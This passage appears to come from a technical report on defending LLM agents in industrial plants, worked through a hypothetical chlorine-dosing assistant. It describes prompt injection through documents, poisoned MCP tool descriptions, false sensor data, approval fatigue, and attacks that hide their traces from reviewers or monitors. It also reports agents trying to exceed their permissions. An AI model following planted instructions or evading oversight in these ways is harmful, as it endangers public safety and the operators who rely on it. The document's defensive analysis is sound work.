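The agencies encourage plants to push data out to AI systems. Where data has to reach business networks, they recommend one-way transfers and storage areas that staff can audit. New connections for AI should go through the plant's existing buffer network, like those for any other new system.

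The agencies advise plants to limit active control by AI unless a person is in the loop, and they warn that problems can escalate before operators notice. A plant should be able to return to ordinary automation or manual operation. Its logs should identify the AI separately from people and other machines, which would at least show that the assistant, not an operator, changed the dose.

If the utility followed all of this, along with the agencies' warning against letting LLMs make safety decisions, the dosing assistant would probably become an adviser on the business network. All four attacks could still produce bad advice, but none could change the dose unless an operator accepted the advice.

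In the guidance, CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check AI output against other sensors, or even with their own senses, which is a useful defence against false facts. A technician with a hand-held chlorine meter could expose both the altered laboratory report and the false readings from the compromised sensor server.

Hidden instructions get much less attention. The main text mentions prompt injection once, as an example in a table of risks, and refers readers to general advice on secure development, integration and testing. That advice includes testing the system with simulated attacks, using ATLAS to learn about attacks on AI, and inspecting prompts and outputs to help prevent data leaks. It doesn't explain how an instruction can arrive in an ordinary document or how to keep such a document away from an agent that can act. The passage recommending ATLAS also recommends MITRE's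 catalogue for business IT, but doesn't mention ATT&CK for ICS.

The guidance on vendors is more detailed. Vendors should disclose how they use AI, list the software components in their products, and tell customers if they discover that the AI can give improper advice. Operators should control when AI features are on. These terms would suit a contract with the sensor manufacturer.

They fit the weather server poorly. A list of software components would not include the server's tool description, because the server sends that text when the assistant connects. The main text has no advice on MCP or poisoned tool descriptions, although some of the same agencies have since addressed MCP elsewhere.

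The guidance also assumes that operators know where AI is running in their plants. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT* argues that AI may already run on devices with authorised access to control systems, even in plants that never approved it. An engineer might install an AI assistant on the laptop used to program PLCs. The plant would then have an LLM connected to its control network, even if its official diagram showed AI only at level 4.

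Human review helps only if the reviewer has good information. Hatami and colleagues warn that attackers could use AI-generated evidence to persuade a reviewer to approve an unsafe action. At the utility, a forged laboratory report might mislead the assistant and then reassure the operator who checks its recommendation.

### Do these attacks bypass conventional security?

Hatami and colleagues write that context poisoning and supply-chain exploits "bypass traditional CPS [cyber-physical system] security models". They argue that MCP lets untrusted tool descriptions, server outputs and false sensor data influence an agent's decisions across boundaries that used to separate systems. The agent's operator also cannot directly control the security of an outside server. Where agents can delegate work, a compromised agent may be able to bypass the isolation between agents by using another agent's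 tools.

Others think existing standards can deal with these attacks if plants apply them to the agent. In *Can AI Be Trusted in Industrial Automation?*, Thermos (2026) concedes that harm can occur when no attacker has compromised a controller, and that a system can pass important security checks and still give unsafe recommendations. Thermos nevertheless recommends IEC 62443 as the foundation, and says the industrial security design should cover data feeds, model services, supplier-maintained components and operator screens once they influence operational decisions. Plants would then add AI-specific tests, including tests with corrupted data and supplier-introduced changes.

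ISA's *Industrial AI and Its Impact on Automation* takes a similar position. ISA, the professional association that leads development of the 62443 series, lists prompt injection and excessive agency among "genuinely new forms of attack". It describes the standards as a comprehensive framework for current and future vulnerabilities but doesn't explain which requirements would stop a prompt injection. Zentera's *How to Secure AI Agent Access to Operational Technology* argues that an agent's access path is a connection into OT, so existing government rules for such connections apply unchanged. Zentera sells access-control products and ISA sells standards and training, so both have a commercial interest in this view.

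Despite their different wording, both sides want plants to treat agents and MCP as part of the control system. Hatami and colleagues are right that conventional controls seldom detect the attack, since none of the controls in the table detects the planted sentence or the poisoned description. But "bypass" is too strong a word for the physical result, because a gateway or safety system works regardless of what the model has read.

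How much this matters depends on how much harm an agent can do within the permitted limits. If an agent can only switch a cooling fan between two safe speeds, conventional limits may be enough. But the dosing assistant can choose any level up to 4 milligrams per litre, including levels too low to kill germs. The utility therefore needs a way to check whether a permitted dose is right for the water at that moment.

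Neither side has tested its claim on a plant with LLM agents. Thermos and ISA report no experiments, and the smart-grid case that Hatami and colleagues use did not involve such agents. The closest evidence is a computer-network benchmark by Shayoni and colleagues, in which checking an approval record that attackers could not alter stopped every attack. Industrial plants already use similar records to manage changes, so the result supports building on conventional controls.

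For existing standards to cover these attacks, plants would also have to apply them more broadly than they usually do. The utility would have to treat the weather company as a supplier, the company's tool description as an input to the dosing system, and the contractor's note as a possible source of commands. IEC 62443 allows this, but an engineer could follow the usual procedure without thinking to do it.

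### New standards and guidance in 2026

Standards bodies are revising their documents, but most of the work that concerns industrial agents is unfinished. In a May 2026 presentation, Belliardi listed eleven parts of IEC 62443 in progress, including the requirements for systems, components and service providers. Belliardi believes that AI in manufacturing must still meet the current standards, but that security standards for systems that rely heavily on AI are more urgent than safety standards and further behind.

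With conventional methods, engineers are expected to reproduce an incident and then patch the faulty part. Belliardi points out that neither may be possible with an autonomous agent. The dosing assistant might obey the contractor's note on Monday and ignore the same note on Tuesday, so the utility could not be sure that it had fixed the problem. The remedy might be to retrain the model, which usually only its developer can do.

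The IEC is also preparing IEC 63718, a series on industrial agents and multi-agent systems. The first five parts cover fundamentals, development, application, design patterns and performance indicators. None is specifically about security, although Belliardi says the work must consider security and safety from the start. A separate three-part standard, ISO/IEC 22440, will set requirements for AI in functional safety.

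In January, NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposed new or expanded guidance on AI for the next revision of SP 800-82. The draft followed in September, and comments closed on November 30. The announcement, NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), lists changes such as more advice on water systems, network monitoring and the protection of system management functions, but the list doesn't include AI.

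NIST is also planning a guide to trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, including operational technology. Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Concept Note*, emphasise resistance to malicious input throughout an AI system's life, predictable behaviour and fail-safe operation. They ask industry which existing security policies "need to be reinterpreted" before they can apply meaningfully to AI in these settings.

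In November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agentic systems and of ways to reduce their effects, with comments open until December 18. It could give industrial and AI security teams common terms for an attack that uses a poisoned document to affect a pump, but it is a general reference and does not set requirements for industrial plants.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the international guidance from May 2026, covers agents in general. Zentera's summary lists five kinds of risk: excessive privileges, flaws in design and configuration, misaligned behaviour, failures that spread between connected parts, and unclear accountability. The agencies advise organisations not to give agents broad access, especially to critical systems. The advice applies to the dosing assistant, but the utility has to combine it with the December 2025 principles to cover both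 the agent and the plant.

Until the new standards are ready, *Scaling AI Responsibly Across Industrial Operations*, from ISACA, an association for IT governance professionals, suggests combining existing documents. It recommends NIST's general frameworks and IEC 62443 for the plant. Where agents reach plant systems through tools, it also recommends the MCP Top 10 from OWASP, a software security non-profit. The utility could use IEC 62443 to protect the dosing zone and the OWASP list to examine the weather server, but its own engineers would have to trace how a sentence from that server could change the dose.

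## Limiting what the agent may do and when a person must approve

The dosing assistant's harmful commands got past most conventional controls because the assistant had permission to change the dose. The utility can withdraw some or all of that permission, or require a person to approve each dose change. Withdrawing permission makes the assistant less useful, and human approval is a weaker safeguard than it looks.

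### Six levels of authority

The table lists the main choices, from least authority to most.

| Authority | What the assistant can do | Attacks that remain | What the utility gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exported data only | Analyse copies of plant data on the business network | False data and poisoned tools can distort its reports, and it can leak the copies | Current answers and follow-up queries |
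| Live reading | Look up present values and describe the plant's condition | A false summary can hide a developing problem, and leaks now include live data | Specific recommendations |
| Advice to an operator | Recommend a dose, which the operator enters by hand | All four attacks can produce bad advice that the operator accepts | Speed and unattended operation |
| Choice among approved procedures | Start a procedure that engineers wrote and tested | The assistant can start a sound procedure at the wrong time, too often or not at all | Responses that nobody wrote in advance |
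| Bounded setpoint changes | Set the dose within fixed limits on its value and rate of change | Wrong doses inside the limits, including small errors that add up | Large or fast corrections |
| Free writing | Write any variable that its account can reach | All of them, and the assistant may also be able to silence alarms | Very little |

At the first three levels, a person makes every physical change. CISA and its partners list making recommendations to operators as a possible use of AI at level 3 of the Purdue model. They also warn that operators who rely too much on AI can miss safety information the AI missed, and can lose the skill of running equipment by hand.

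An agent needs a connection to the control network to read live data, and a configuration error can turn that connection into write access. It is safer to give the agent an account whose writes the SCADA system always rejects than to rely on a list of excluded tools, which has nineteen entries for WinCC OA.

Limits on setpoints mainly buy time. Suppose the dosing server accepts no dose above 1.0 milligrams per litre and lets the assistant's corrections raise the level by at most 0.2 a day. The first limit blocks the weather server's dose of 1.3. The second slows the attack with the altered laboratory report, which previously took six reports to trip the safety system at 4. The level now needs

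(4 − 0.8) / 0.2 = 16 days

to get there, and a technician with a hand-held meter would probably notice well before that. But if the chlorine level really did fall from 0.8 to 0.2, the assistant would need three days to restore it, so an operator has to be able to step in.

### Layered permissions and playbooks

*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes the controls on AI agents that help run a large cloud provider's computer network. The infrastructure is data-centre equipment, but a wrong command there can also do immediate damage.

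One approach distinguishes four types of actor: people, AI agents, conventional software services and playbooks. A playbook is a fixed sequence of steps that engineers have written, reviewed and tested. Services and playbooks can hold limited write permissions because they behave predictably. An agent may respond to the same input in different ways, so by default it can only read.

Each request has to pass five layers of permission. The last column applies them to the water utility.

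| Layer | Example from the cloud network | Possible rule for the dosing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | The user must belong to a security group | Only control-room staff can use the assistant |
| Tool | The agent can use the network map but not the device connection | It can use the historian but not the PLC programming tool |
| Function | It can read device information but not change settings | It can read alarms but not reset them |
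| Parameter | The system refuses names that begin with "prod" | It can act on one dosing pump only |
| Execution context | Only during an active incident, and on at most ten devices | Only while an operator is on shift |

The system refuses anything that no rule permits, and a refusal at any layer is final. It also leaves tools out of the model's context if the agent may not use them. Malik and colleagues found that agents regularly tried to call tools outside their permitted set because the models hallucinated abilities.

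An agent works on behalf of a particular person and can never do more than that person is allowed to do. This would stop a clerk from using the dosing assistant to operate the plant. It would not stop a hidden instruction in a contractor's note if an operator asked the assistant to read the note, because the assistant would then have the operator's permissions.

When an agent finds a fault that needs a change, it hands the work to a playbook that has the necessary permission. Some changes require temporary access, which lasts at most eight hours and which agents can use only through a playbook. Changes to production systems need approval from several people, and an agent cannot start the request.

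At the utility, a playbook for low chlorine could read the utility's own sensor, wait ten minutes, read it again, and add 0.1 only if both readings were below 0.6. If the altered laboratory report led the assistant to start this playbook, the sensor would show 0.8 and the playbook would stop. This protection depends on the playbook collecting its own facts, because a playbook that took the reading or the dose from the assistant would carry out the attack. An attacker might still do harm by starting a correct procedure at a bad moment, such as flushing a water main while firefighters need the pressure.

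The system ran for eight months with more than 20 agents and 60 playbooks. Malik and colleagues report no unauthorised writes, and say the system detected 47 attempts to exceed permissions and blocked them all. It refused 0.3% of legitimate operations and took an average of 3.2 milliseconds per decision.

These figures show that such controls are practical, but give little evidence of how well they withstand attacks. They count a change as unauthorised only if it broke the rules, so they would miss a harmful change that the rules allowed. The paper lists prompt injection as a threat and proposes cleaning inputs and checking parameters, but reports no test of either against an attacker. It also describes agents as read-only, although its table of production permissions lets them write to monitoring systems and to some business and software-development systems. In a plant, an agent that could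 write monitoring data might be able to hide its own effects.

### Permissions that end with the task

An attacker can use a standing permission long after the task that justified it has ended. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces standing permissions with leases. Each lease specifies the agent, the task, the object the agent may change, the permitted operations and an expiry time. The lease ends early if the task changes or someone withdraws approval. If a person takes over, the agent loses its write access.

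The agents in this work change computer-aided designs and run simulations, so they don't control a live process. In one test, a simulation took about 91 seconds, but the agent's permission lasted only 60. The system set the result aside until it had confirmed that the design had not changed. A plant could likewise hold a late command until it had confirmed that conditions had not changed, since the correct dose may change within hours.

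The researchers built 29 hazardous cases. A setup that trusted the tools' success messages accepted all 29, while their full set of rules accepted none. They say this shows agreement with their own specification and doesn't give a probability of safety. Of another 24 cases, a baseline with policy checks, logging and a human-approval component accepted 20. Their system again accepted none, but they had added new rules for 15 of the faults. The baseline was also their own simplified version of such controls, so the result doesn't measure how well human reviewers perform.

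In a trial with real design software, a language model worked on metal brackets and cooling plates, and the system accepted 49 changes into the official record. A checking script passed 48 of them. It passed 17 of the 18 brackets for which the design tool had recorded that the mounting interface was no longer intact. The software that connected the tool to the rules always reported a match, whatever the tool had recorded. One bracket had a hole centred at 120.5 millimetres on a plate about 120 millimetres long.

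Wang and colleagues repaired that connection, and a replay of the old records flagged all 18 brackets. Other parts of the framework, including links to company identity systems and commercial design software, are still only designs. The system handed 18 of 72 simulated tasks to a person when the model ran out of turns, but the researchers did not study what the person would do next.

### Why permission cannot recognise a harmful command

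An access rule allows or refuses a command based on who is asking, which function they want, what value they supply and perhaps the time of day. If these are the same in two situations, the rule must allow both or refuse both. For example, setting the chlorine dose to 1.0 may be right when the river water is dirty and uses up chlorine quickly, but wrong when the water already contains too much chlorine. Telling these situations apart requires a check that also uses the state of the process.

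Even a check on the current state can miss harm that builds up over several steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". A planted instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are acceptable, but the file contains data the user prohibited the agent from sending.

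The same pattern could occur at a plant. An agent with permission to adjust alarms might raise the threshold for the high-chlorine alarm during maintenance, then increase the chlorine dose the next day. An operator who saw only the second request would not know that the alarm could no longer warn of too much chlorine.

### What the approver needs to see

A useful approval request shows the exact command, the current state of the process, the predicted effect and the source of the request. For the weather server's poisoned description, the request might contain the following.

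| Information | Example | Where it should come from |
|---|---|---|
| Exact command | Set the chlorine dose to 1.3 milligrams per litre | The dosing server |
| Current state | 0.8 on the utility's sensor and 0.8 on this morning's hand-held test | Instruments that the agent cannot alter |
| Predicted effect | Chlorine rises to about 1.3, above the usual range | A calculation made outside the agent |
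| Source of the request | The operator asked for 0.8, and the context also contains text from the weather company | The host's log |

The mismatch between 0.8 and 1.3 is obvious here, but it would be hidden if the approval prompt read only "Allow the assistant to adjust chlorine?" The approval should also be limited to this command, so that the system requires a new approval if the agent later changes the value.

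Hossain and colleagues measured how much such information helps. They divided 80 unpaid volunteers among four versions of an approval screen. Each person judged 12 requests in office tasks such as email and purchasing, and half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
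| Exact tool arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| User's instructions and full event log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last version showed the user's original restriction, the exact action and a short statement of the combined effect on one screen, with links to the supporting events. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Whether organising those facts helped further is uncertain, because after statistical adjustment the estimate ranged from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 more. When a violation depended on several steps, people using either of the last two versions approved 7 unsafe requests out of 30.

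### How well people review agents

Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, and their task was easier than a control-room operator's. They had only 12 requests to judge, half of them unsafe, while an operator might see hundreds of harmless requests before a malicious one.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a much larger experiment that came closer to that situation. 1,053 paid testers worked with the company's coding agent, and partway through each session the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for people who had already answered 50 or more requests.

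The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about damage. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check. But its data from ordinary use also support the result. Users approved 97% of permission requests, although most of those were probably safe. They rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, which suggests people pay more attention to occasional, substantial decisions than to frequent small ones.

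This decline in attention is called approval fatigue, and it usually leads to standing approval. In veganmosfet's demonstration, the engineer's earlier click on "always accept" let a hidden instruction switch on the pump. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can run almost any program on a computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and attributed 80 of them partly to automatic approval and 31 to requests that showed a command but not its effect.

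More checking doesn't always help a supervisor find a problem. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people who supervised an agent's programming. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same whether or not they were likely to find the problem. At the utility, an operator might check three times that the dosing server had accepted a command without learning whether the laboratory report was true.

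Reviewers also disagree about what is dangerous. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), people labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not, and their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If a plant leaves this judgement to whoever is on shift, the same action will probably be judged risky on some shifts and safe on others.

Fatigue does not affect an automated reviewer. Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. In a separate evaluation by the company Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models with the check on. Only 0.09% succeeded with no such safeguard, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. The attacks aimed at harms such as data theft and fraud. A false chlorine reading gives this kind of check much less to detect, because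 the resulting command matches what the user wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

None of these experiments involved plant operators, who have training and know their equipment. That could make them better reviewers, but they also have alarms to answer and a process to run.

### The agent's own explanation

Agents usually explain the actions they propose, and a busy operator may read only the explanation. If an attacker has poisoned the context, the text that produced the command also shapes the explanation. The dosing assistant could cite warm weather to justify the extra 0.5 and leave out that the figure came from a weather company.

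Attackers can aim for this. Participants in He and Zharmagambetov's competition, for example, had to keep any sign of the attack out of the agent's final reply. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind on anticipated attacks designed to tire reviewers out, or to give them harmless-looking summaries that they will trust because a machine wrote them.

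An assistant given a false fact can explain its reasoning honestly and still mislead the operator. It would report that the laboratory measured 0.2 and propose adding 0.6 for that reason. An operator who checked the reasoning would find nothing wrong with it.

Hossain and colleagues therefore built their approval screen on a separate program that records each tool call and tracks which files came from which data. The program never uses the agent's own account of its actions. In tests without human reviewers, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it also blocked the actions it flagged, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. A plant would need a similar record of which documents and tool descriptions the model had read before each command.

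### Deciding which actions need approval

The most detailed official advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the NSA (2026), ASD's ACSC and other agencies released on April 30, 2026. It recommends giving each agent its own identity and only the privileges its task requires, and issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when they are needed. A central service should check permission at every request, because an attacker can exploit an "allow" decision that was correct when the agent started but no longer is. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges.

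The agencies' examples show why narrow privileges matter. In one, a company gives an agent broad write access so it can install software updates. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent does both because its permissions allow it to.

The agencies say that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when a person needs to approve an action. The decision should depend on the action's possible impact, how likely that impact is, and whether anyone can reverse it. A person should approve high-impact actions in advance, and any request to delete logs should wait for review. For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies suggest having several agents approve. That would help against random mistakes, but agents that all read the same false laboratory report would probably agree with each other.

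They also recommend starting with little autonomy, extending it as evidence accumulates, and keeping the option to withdraw it. They say that, for now, organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Under a strict reading, the dosing assistant could only give advice.

If the utility did let the assistant act, the number of approval requests would matter as much as their content. An assistant that needed approval to adjust the dose every 15 minutes would send an operator 48 requests in a 12-hour shift, close to the number at which Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of dangerous commands. The utility could instead require approval only for larger changes and let the assistant make small ones within the daily limit, which might mean one or two requests a shift. The assistant would still have no permission to change alarms or safety limits, so a tired operator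 couldn't approve such a change by accident.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends choosing reviewers with the expertise to judge the output, rotating them between tasks, and having them regularly practice doing the work without AI. It also recommends choosing reviewers who don't benefit from approving. For example, a shift manager with a production target may be the wrong person to approve a command that keeps the plant running.

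## Vetting tool providers and keeping untrusted text away from commands

Permission limits and human approval apply to a command after the model has chosen it. A plant can also intervene earlier by vetting the tools it loads and designing the agent so that outside text never reaches the part that plans commands.

### Admitting a tool

The NSA's MCP guidance of May 2026 is a good starting point for vetting tools. It is for organisations in general, so the steps below apply it to the water utility, which wants to add the weather server to its dosing assistant.

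1. Choose a server that someone still maintains. Many popular MCP servers no longer have active maintainers, so nobody may fix new flaws in them.
2. Host the server on the utility's own computers where possible. The weather company then cannot change the code unless the utility installs an update.
3. Review the code as strictly as the utility reviews any software, and read everything the server sends to the model, including tool names, descriptions and parameter definitions.
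4. Fix the version by recording the exact release and turning off automatic updates.
5. Hash the approved tool definition, and sign the messages that pass between the agent and the server.
6. Approve every change again, even a change of wording.
7. Isolate the server from other servers and from the dosing tool.
8. Filter the server's traffic and log every call.

Fixing versions and hashing tool definitions go beyond the NSA's advice. The agency recommends recording versions but doesn't recommend a way to block changes.

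Engineers should review a new server on a computer that isn't connected to the plant. The NSA describes a flaw in MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers, that let attackers run their own code by sending the program crafted messages. Version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw.

A hash is a short code computed from a text or file, and changing even one character produces a different code. The utility would compute a hash from each tool's approved name, description and parameter definitions. The host would recompute it whenever the server sends its list of tools, including during a session, and refuse any tool whose hash had changed.

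The utility should also hash the program files, because a hash of the tool's description alone might not have revealed the malicious update to postmark-mcp. Staying on an earlier version would have protected its users.

A digital signature lets the recipient check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. MCP relies on the network connection for encryption and has no built-in signatures, so the NSA suggests adding them, along with an expiry time and protection against replay. In a replay attack, someone records a genuine message and sends it again later. If the message was "raise the dose by 0.1", five replays would raise the dose by 0.5. A command that states the final value, such as "set the dose to 0.8", is safer because an immediate repeat changes nothing.

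Tool servers have to be isolated from each other both on the computer and in the agent's context. The operating system can confine each server to the files and network addresses it needs. This would stop a hostile weather server from reading the dosing server's access token, but the weather tool's description would still be in the same context as the dosing tool's. The NSA recommends grouping tools by the sensitivity of their data and gives weather data as an example of a public group. The utility could therefore run the weather server with a separate agent that has no write tools and passes on only a temperature.

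The NSA recommends filtering traffic that leaves the plant so that only listed addresses and methods are allowed. It also recommends treating every tool's output as untrusted, even if the tool has passed review. Software should check the output's length, search it for forbidden words and limit how often the tool can respond. Logs should record each call's exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result.

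### Which component can enforce each step

A control works only if the component applying it can detect the attack and stop it. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) sorts 49 attacks by the component best placed to stop them. It divides an MCP system into six layers: the model, the host, the client, the server, the network connection, and the registry and supply chain through which people obtain tools. For each attack, it identifies the earliest layer that could prevent it and another that could limit the damage if prevention failed.

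One of their examples is a tool that turns malicious after approval. A registry can examine only the description and declared interface that the provider submits, so it approves the tool. The malicious behaviour appears later, while the tool is running, and only the host can notice it then. A utility that relied on a registry's approval would therefore have no protection when the attack began.

The table applies these layers to the utility's procedure and considers a provider that was malicious from the start.

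| Step | Where the utility can enforce it | Against a provider that was always malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a maintained server | Registry | Fails, because an attacker can maintain a project well |
| Host it locally | Server | Prevents secret changes, but the malicious code now runs inside the plant |
| Review code and descriptions | Registry or the utility's own staff | May find the attack, unless it is well hidden or runs on the provider's computers |
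| Fix the version and hash the definition | Supply chain and host | Fails, because it preserves the malicious version |
| Sign messages | Client and server | Fails, because the provider can sign false data |
| Approve changes again | Host | Fails if the first approved version was malicious |
| Isolate the server | Host and server | Limits what the server can reach or influence |
| Filter traffic | Network connection and host | Stops data going to unlisted addresses, but not false answers |
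| Log calls | Host | Helps staff trace the attack afterwards |

Hashes and signatures detect changes, so they help against someone who takes over an honest provider. They have nothing to detect if the provider planned the attack before the utility approved the tool. Isolation and filtering still help in that case because they don't depend on the provider's honesty.

Filtering has limits too. A filter that checked only the destination server would probably have missed the copying by postmark-mcp, because the tool copied emails that users were already sending, so its traffic to the mail service would have looked ordinary.

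Rostamzadeh and colleagues also checked 13 existing defences against their list of attacks. Most scan tools before use or monitor them while they run. Very few protect the network connection, and none covered even half of the attacks that the host should stop. They assessed what each defence is designed to do, not how well it performs, so actual protection may be weaker.

For a plant, buying a scanner mostly helps with the review step. Industrial engineers already know how to protect network connections, but a host that checks hashes and separates contexts may require custom software.

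### Separating reading from acting

Even a trustworthy tool can deliver text written by an outsider, such as a laboratory report. Several research designs therefore split the agent in two. One part reads the outside text and converts it into fields of a fixed type, such as a number or a date, while the part that plans the commands has no access to the original text.

The programmer Simon Willison proposed this division in 2023. Debenedetti and colleagues developed it into CaMeL in 2025, adding labels that record where each piece of data came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026) extends that design and explains how it works. At the utility, it would work roughly as follows.

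1. An operator asks the assistant to read the laboratory's latest chlorine result and make up any shortfall below 0.8 milligrams per litre.
2. A planning model reads the request but not the report. It writes a short program that fetches the report, extracts the chlorine level, subtracts it from 0.8 and calls the dosing tool.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When it reaches the report, it gives the text to a second model that has no tools and asks for one number.
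4. The interpreter stores the number with a label that records its source and who may read it.
5. Before calling the dosing tool, the interpreter checks the labels against rules that the utility has set.

Suppose the report contains a hidden instruction to run the high-pressure pump at full speed. The instruction may mislead the reading model, but that model cannot call a tool, and the instruction won't fit into a field that accepts only a number. The planning model wrote the program before the report was opened, so the program contains no command for the pump.

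Willison's division protects the steps of the plan but not the values the plan uses. For example, a user might ask an agent to send a document to the address in a contact file. An attacker who changed the address could redirect the document without adding a step. CaMeL uses its labels to prevent this.

A value computed from other values carries all their sources. If x is the laboratory's figure, then

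sources(0.8 − x) = sources(0.8) ∪ sources(x) = {operator, laboratory}

The utility could forbid using any value from an outside source to set a dose or choose which pump to control. The NSA recommends a simpler version of this rule, which is to stop values of unclear origin from passing between tools.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that the design works without changing the model, which suits a plant that rents its model from an AI company. The design also adds to ordinary isolation, because a sandbox can allow or forbid email but cannot detect whether a permitted email contains data from a confidential file. However, the planning model writes its programs in a form of Python, and some features of that language make it hard to prove in advance where data will go.

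A poisoned tool description gets around this separation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *MINDGUARD* that the planning model has to read the descriptions to identify the available tools, so a malicious one reaches the part of the agent that the design is meant to protect. The weather server's description could cause the planning model to write "add 0.5" into the program, and the interpreter would then treat 0.5 as part of the trusted plan.

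Their own detector measures how much attention the model gives each tool's description while producing a call, and raises an alarm if a tool that the model isn't calling strongly affects that call. Its average precision was 94% to 99%. The detector needs access to the model's internal calculations, so a plant could use it with an open-weight model but would depend on the provider with a rented one. A simpler precaution is for the utility's engineers to write their own descriptions of third-party tools and show the model only those.

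### Three later designs

CaMeL's planning model has to plan every step before it sees any results. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lets the main agent decide each step as it goes. Before calling a tool, the agent lists the fields it needs. A temporary worker model reads the raw output, which never enters the main agent's context, and returns those fields. If the worker requests a tool that changes something, another model compares the request with the user's task without reading the raw output.

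Keeping raw text out of the context also prevents it from influencing the model's later decisions. In tasks with four tool calls and no defence, Wen and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time when the malicious text arrived in the first result, but only 5.9% when it arrived in the third. Text that arrives earlier is in the context for more of the model's decisions.

AgentSys has two weaknesses that matter for a plant. Its software checks that the worker's answer is in JSON, a standard format for structured data, but doesn't check that each field has the declared type. A text field can also carry an instruction, such as an order added after a person's name. The main agent's own tool calls also skip the check that applies to workers, so a harmful dose command would go straight to the dosing server. The utility would need to add ordinary code that rejects anything but a number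 in the chlorine field, and another check on the dosing command.

*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the acting agent read everything but puts an auditor between it and its tools. The auditor is a second model that receives the user's request, the agent's standing instructions and a cleaned record of earlier calls, but no raw outside text. It checks whether the tool suits the agent's role, whether the action serves the user's request and whether the values match what the user specified.

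If a call fails, the auditor explains why and the agent gets one chance to correct it. The system then carries out the corrected call without auditing it again. Allowing a correction keeps the agent useful, because it completed only 13% of tasks during indirect attacks when the system just blocked failed calls. For equipment that can hurt people, though, the corrected call needs a check too. In tests without attacks, auditing raised the average time per task from 6.45 to 9.10 seconds, which would make little difference to chlorine dosing.

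*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Argus, a system that moves the check into the kernel, the core of the operating system that every program must use to open a file or contact another computer. Argus works out from the user's request which files and addresses the agent needs. It pauses other risky operations, such as sending data to a new address or deleting an existing file, until a set of rules or a language model has judged them. If Argus refuses an operation, it ends only the program responsible, so the agent can try another way to finish the task.

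Argus could stop a deceived assistant from sending plant data to a stranger. But it allows or blocks an operation based on what the user has authorised, not on the operation's content, so it would treat a message to an approved server the same whether it set the dose to 0.8 or 1.3. Kashyap and colleagues say their guarantee doesn't cover attacks that use only permitted operations, and those are the attacks the utility should worry about most.

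### Security and lost usefulness

The designs differ in how many attacks they stop and how much useful work the agent can still do. The usual test is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases in banking, travel, workplace messaging and office work. Kashyap and colleagues built another benchmark, ORBIT, for Argus, in which an agent runs real commands on a Linux computer. ORBIT has 126 attack scenarios, and an attack counts as successful if it works in any of five runs. Neither benchmark includes industrial equipment.

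The table includes two detectors, PIGuard and DataSentinel, which look for malicious text and block it.

| Defence | Test and model | Attack success rate, before → after | User tasks completed, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 30.7% → 0% | 63.5% → 30.0% |
| AgentSys | AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 30.7% → 0.8% | 63.5% → 64.4% |
| PIGuard (detector) | AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 30.7% → 0.9% | 63.5% → 43.3% |
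| AgentVisor | AgentDojo, GPT-4o, most effective attack | 45.1% → 0.7% | 85.0% → 85.0% |
| CaMeL | ORBIT, GPT-5.1 | 97.3% → 45.2% | 98.4% → 77.0% |
| Argus | ORBIT, GPT-5.1 | 97.3% → 38.9% | 98.4% → 98.2% |
| DataSentinel (detector) | ORBIT, GPT-5.1 | 97.3% → 77.8% | 98.4% → 100% |

The AgentDojo completion rates are for tasks without an attack. The two benchmarks' results are not comparable because the attacks differ and ORBIT gives the attacker five chances.

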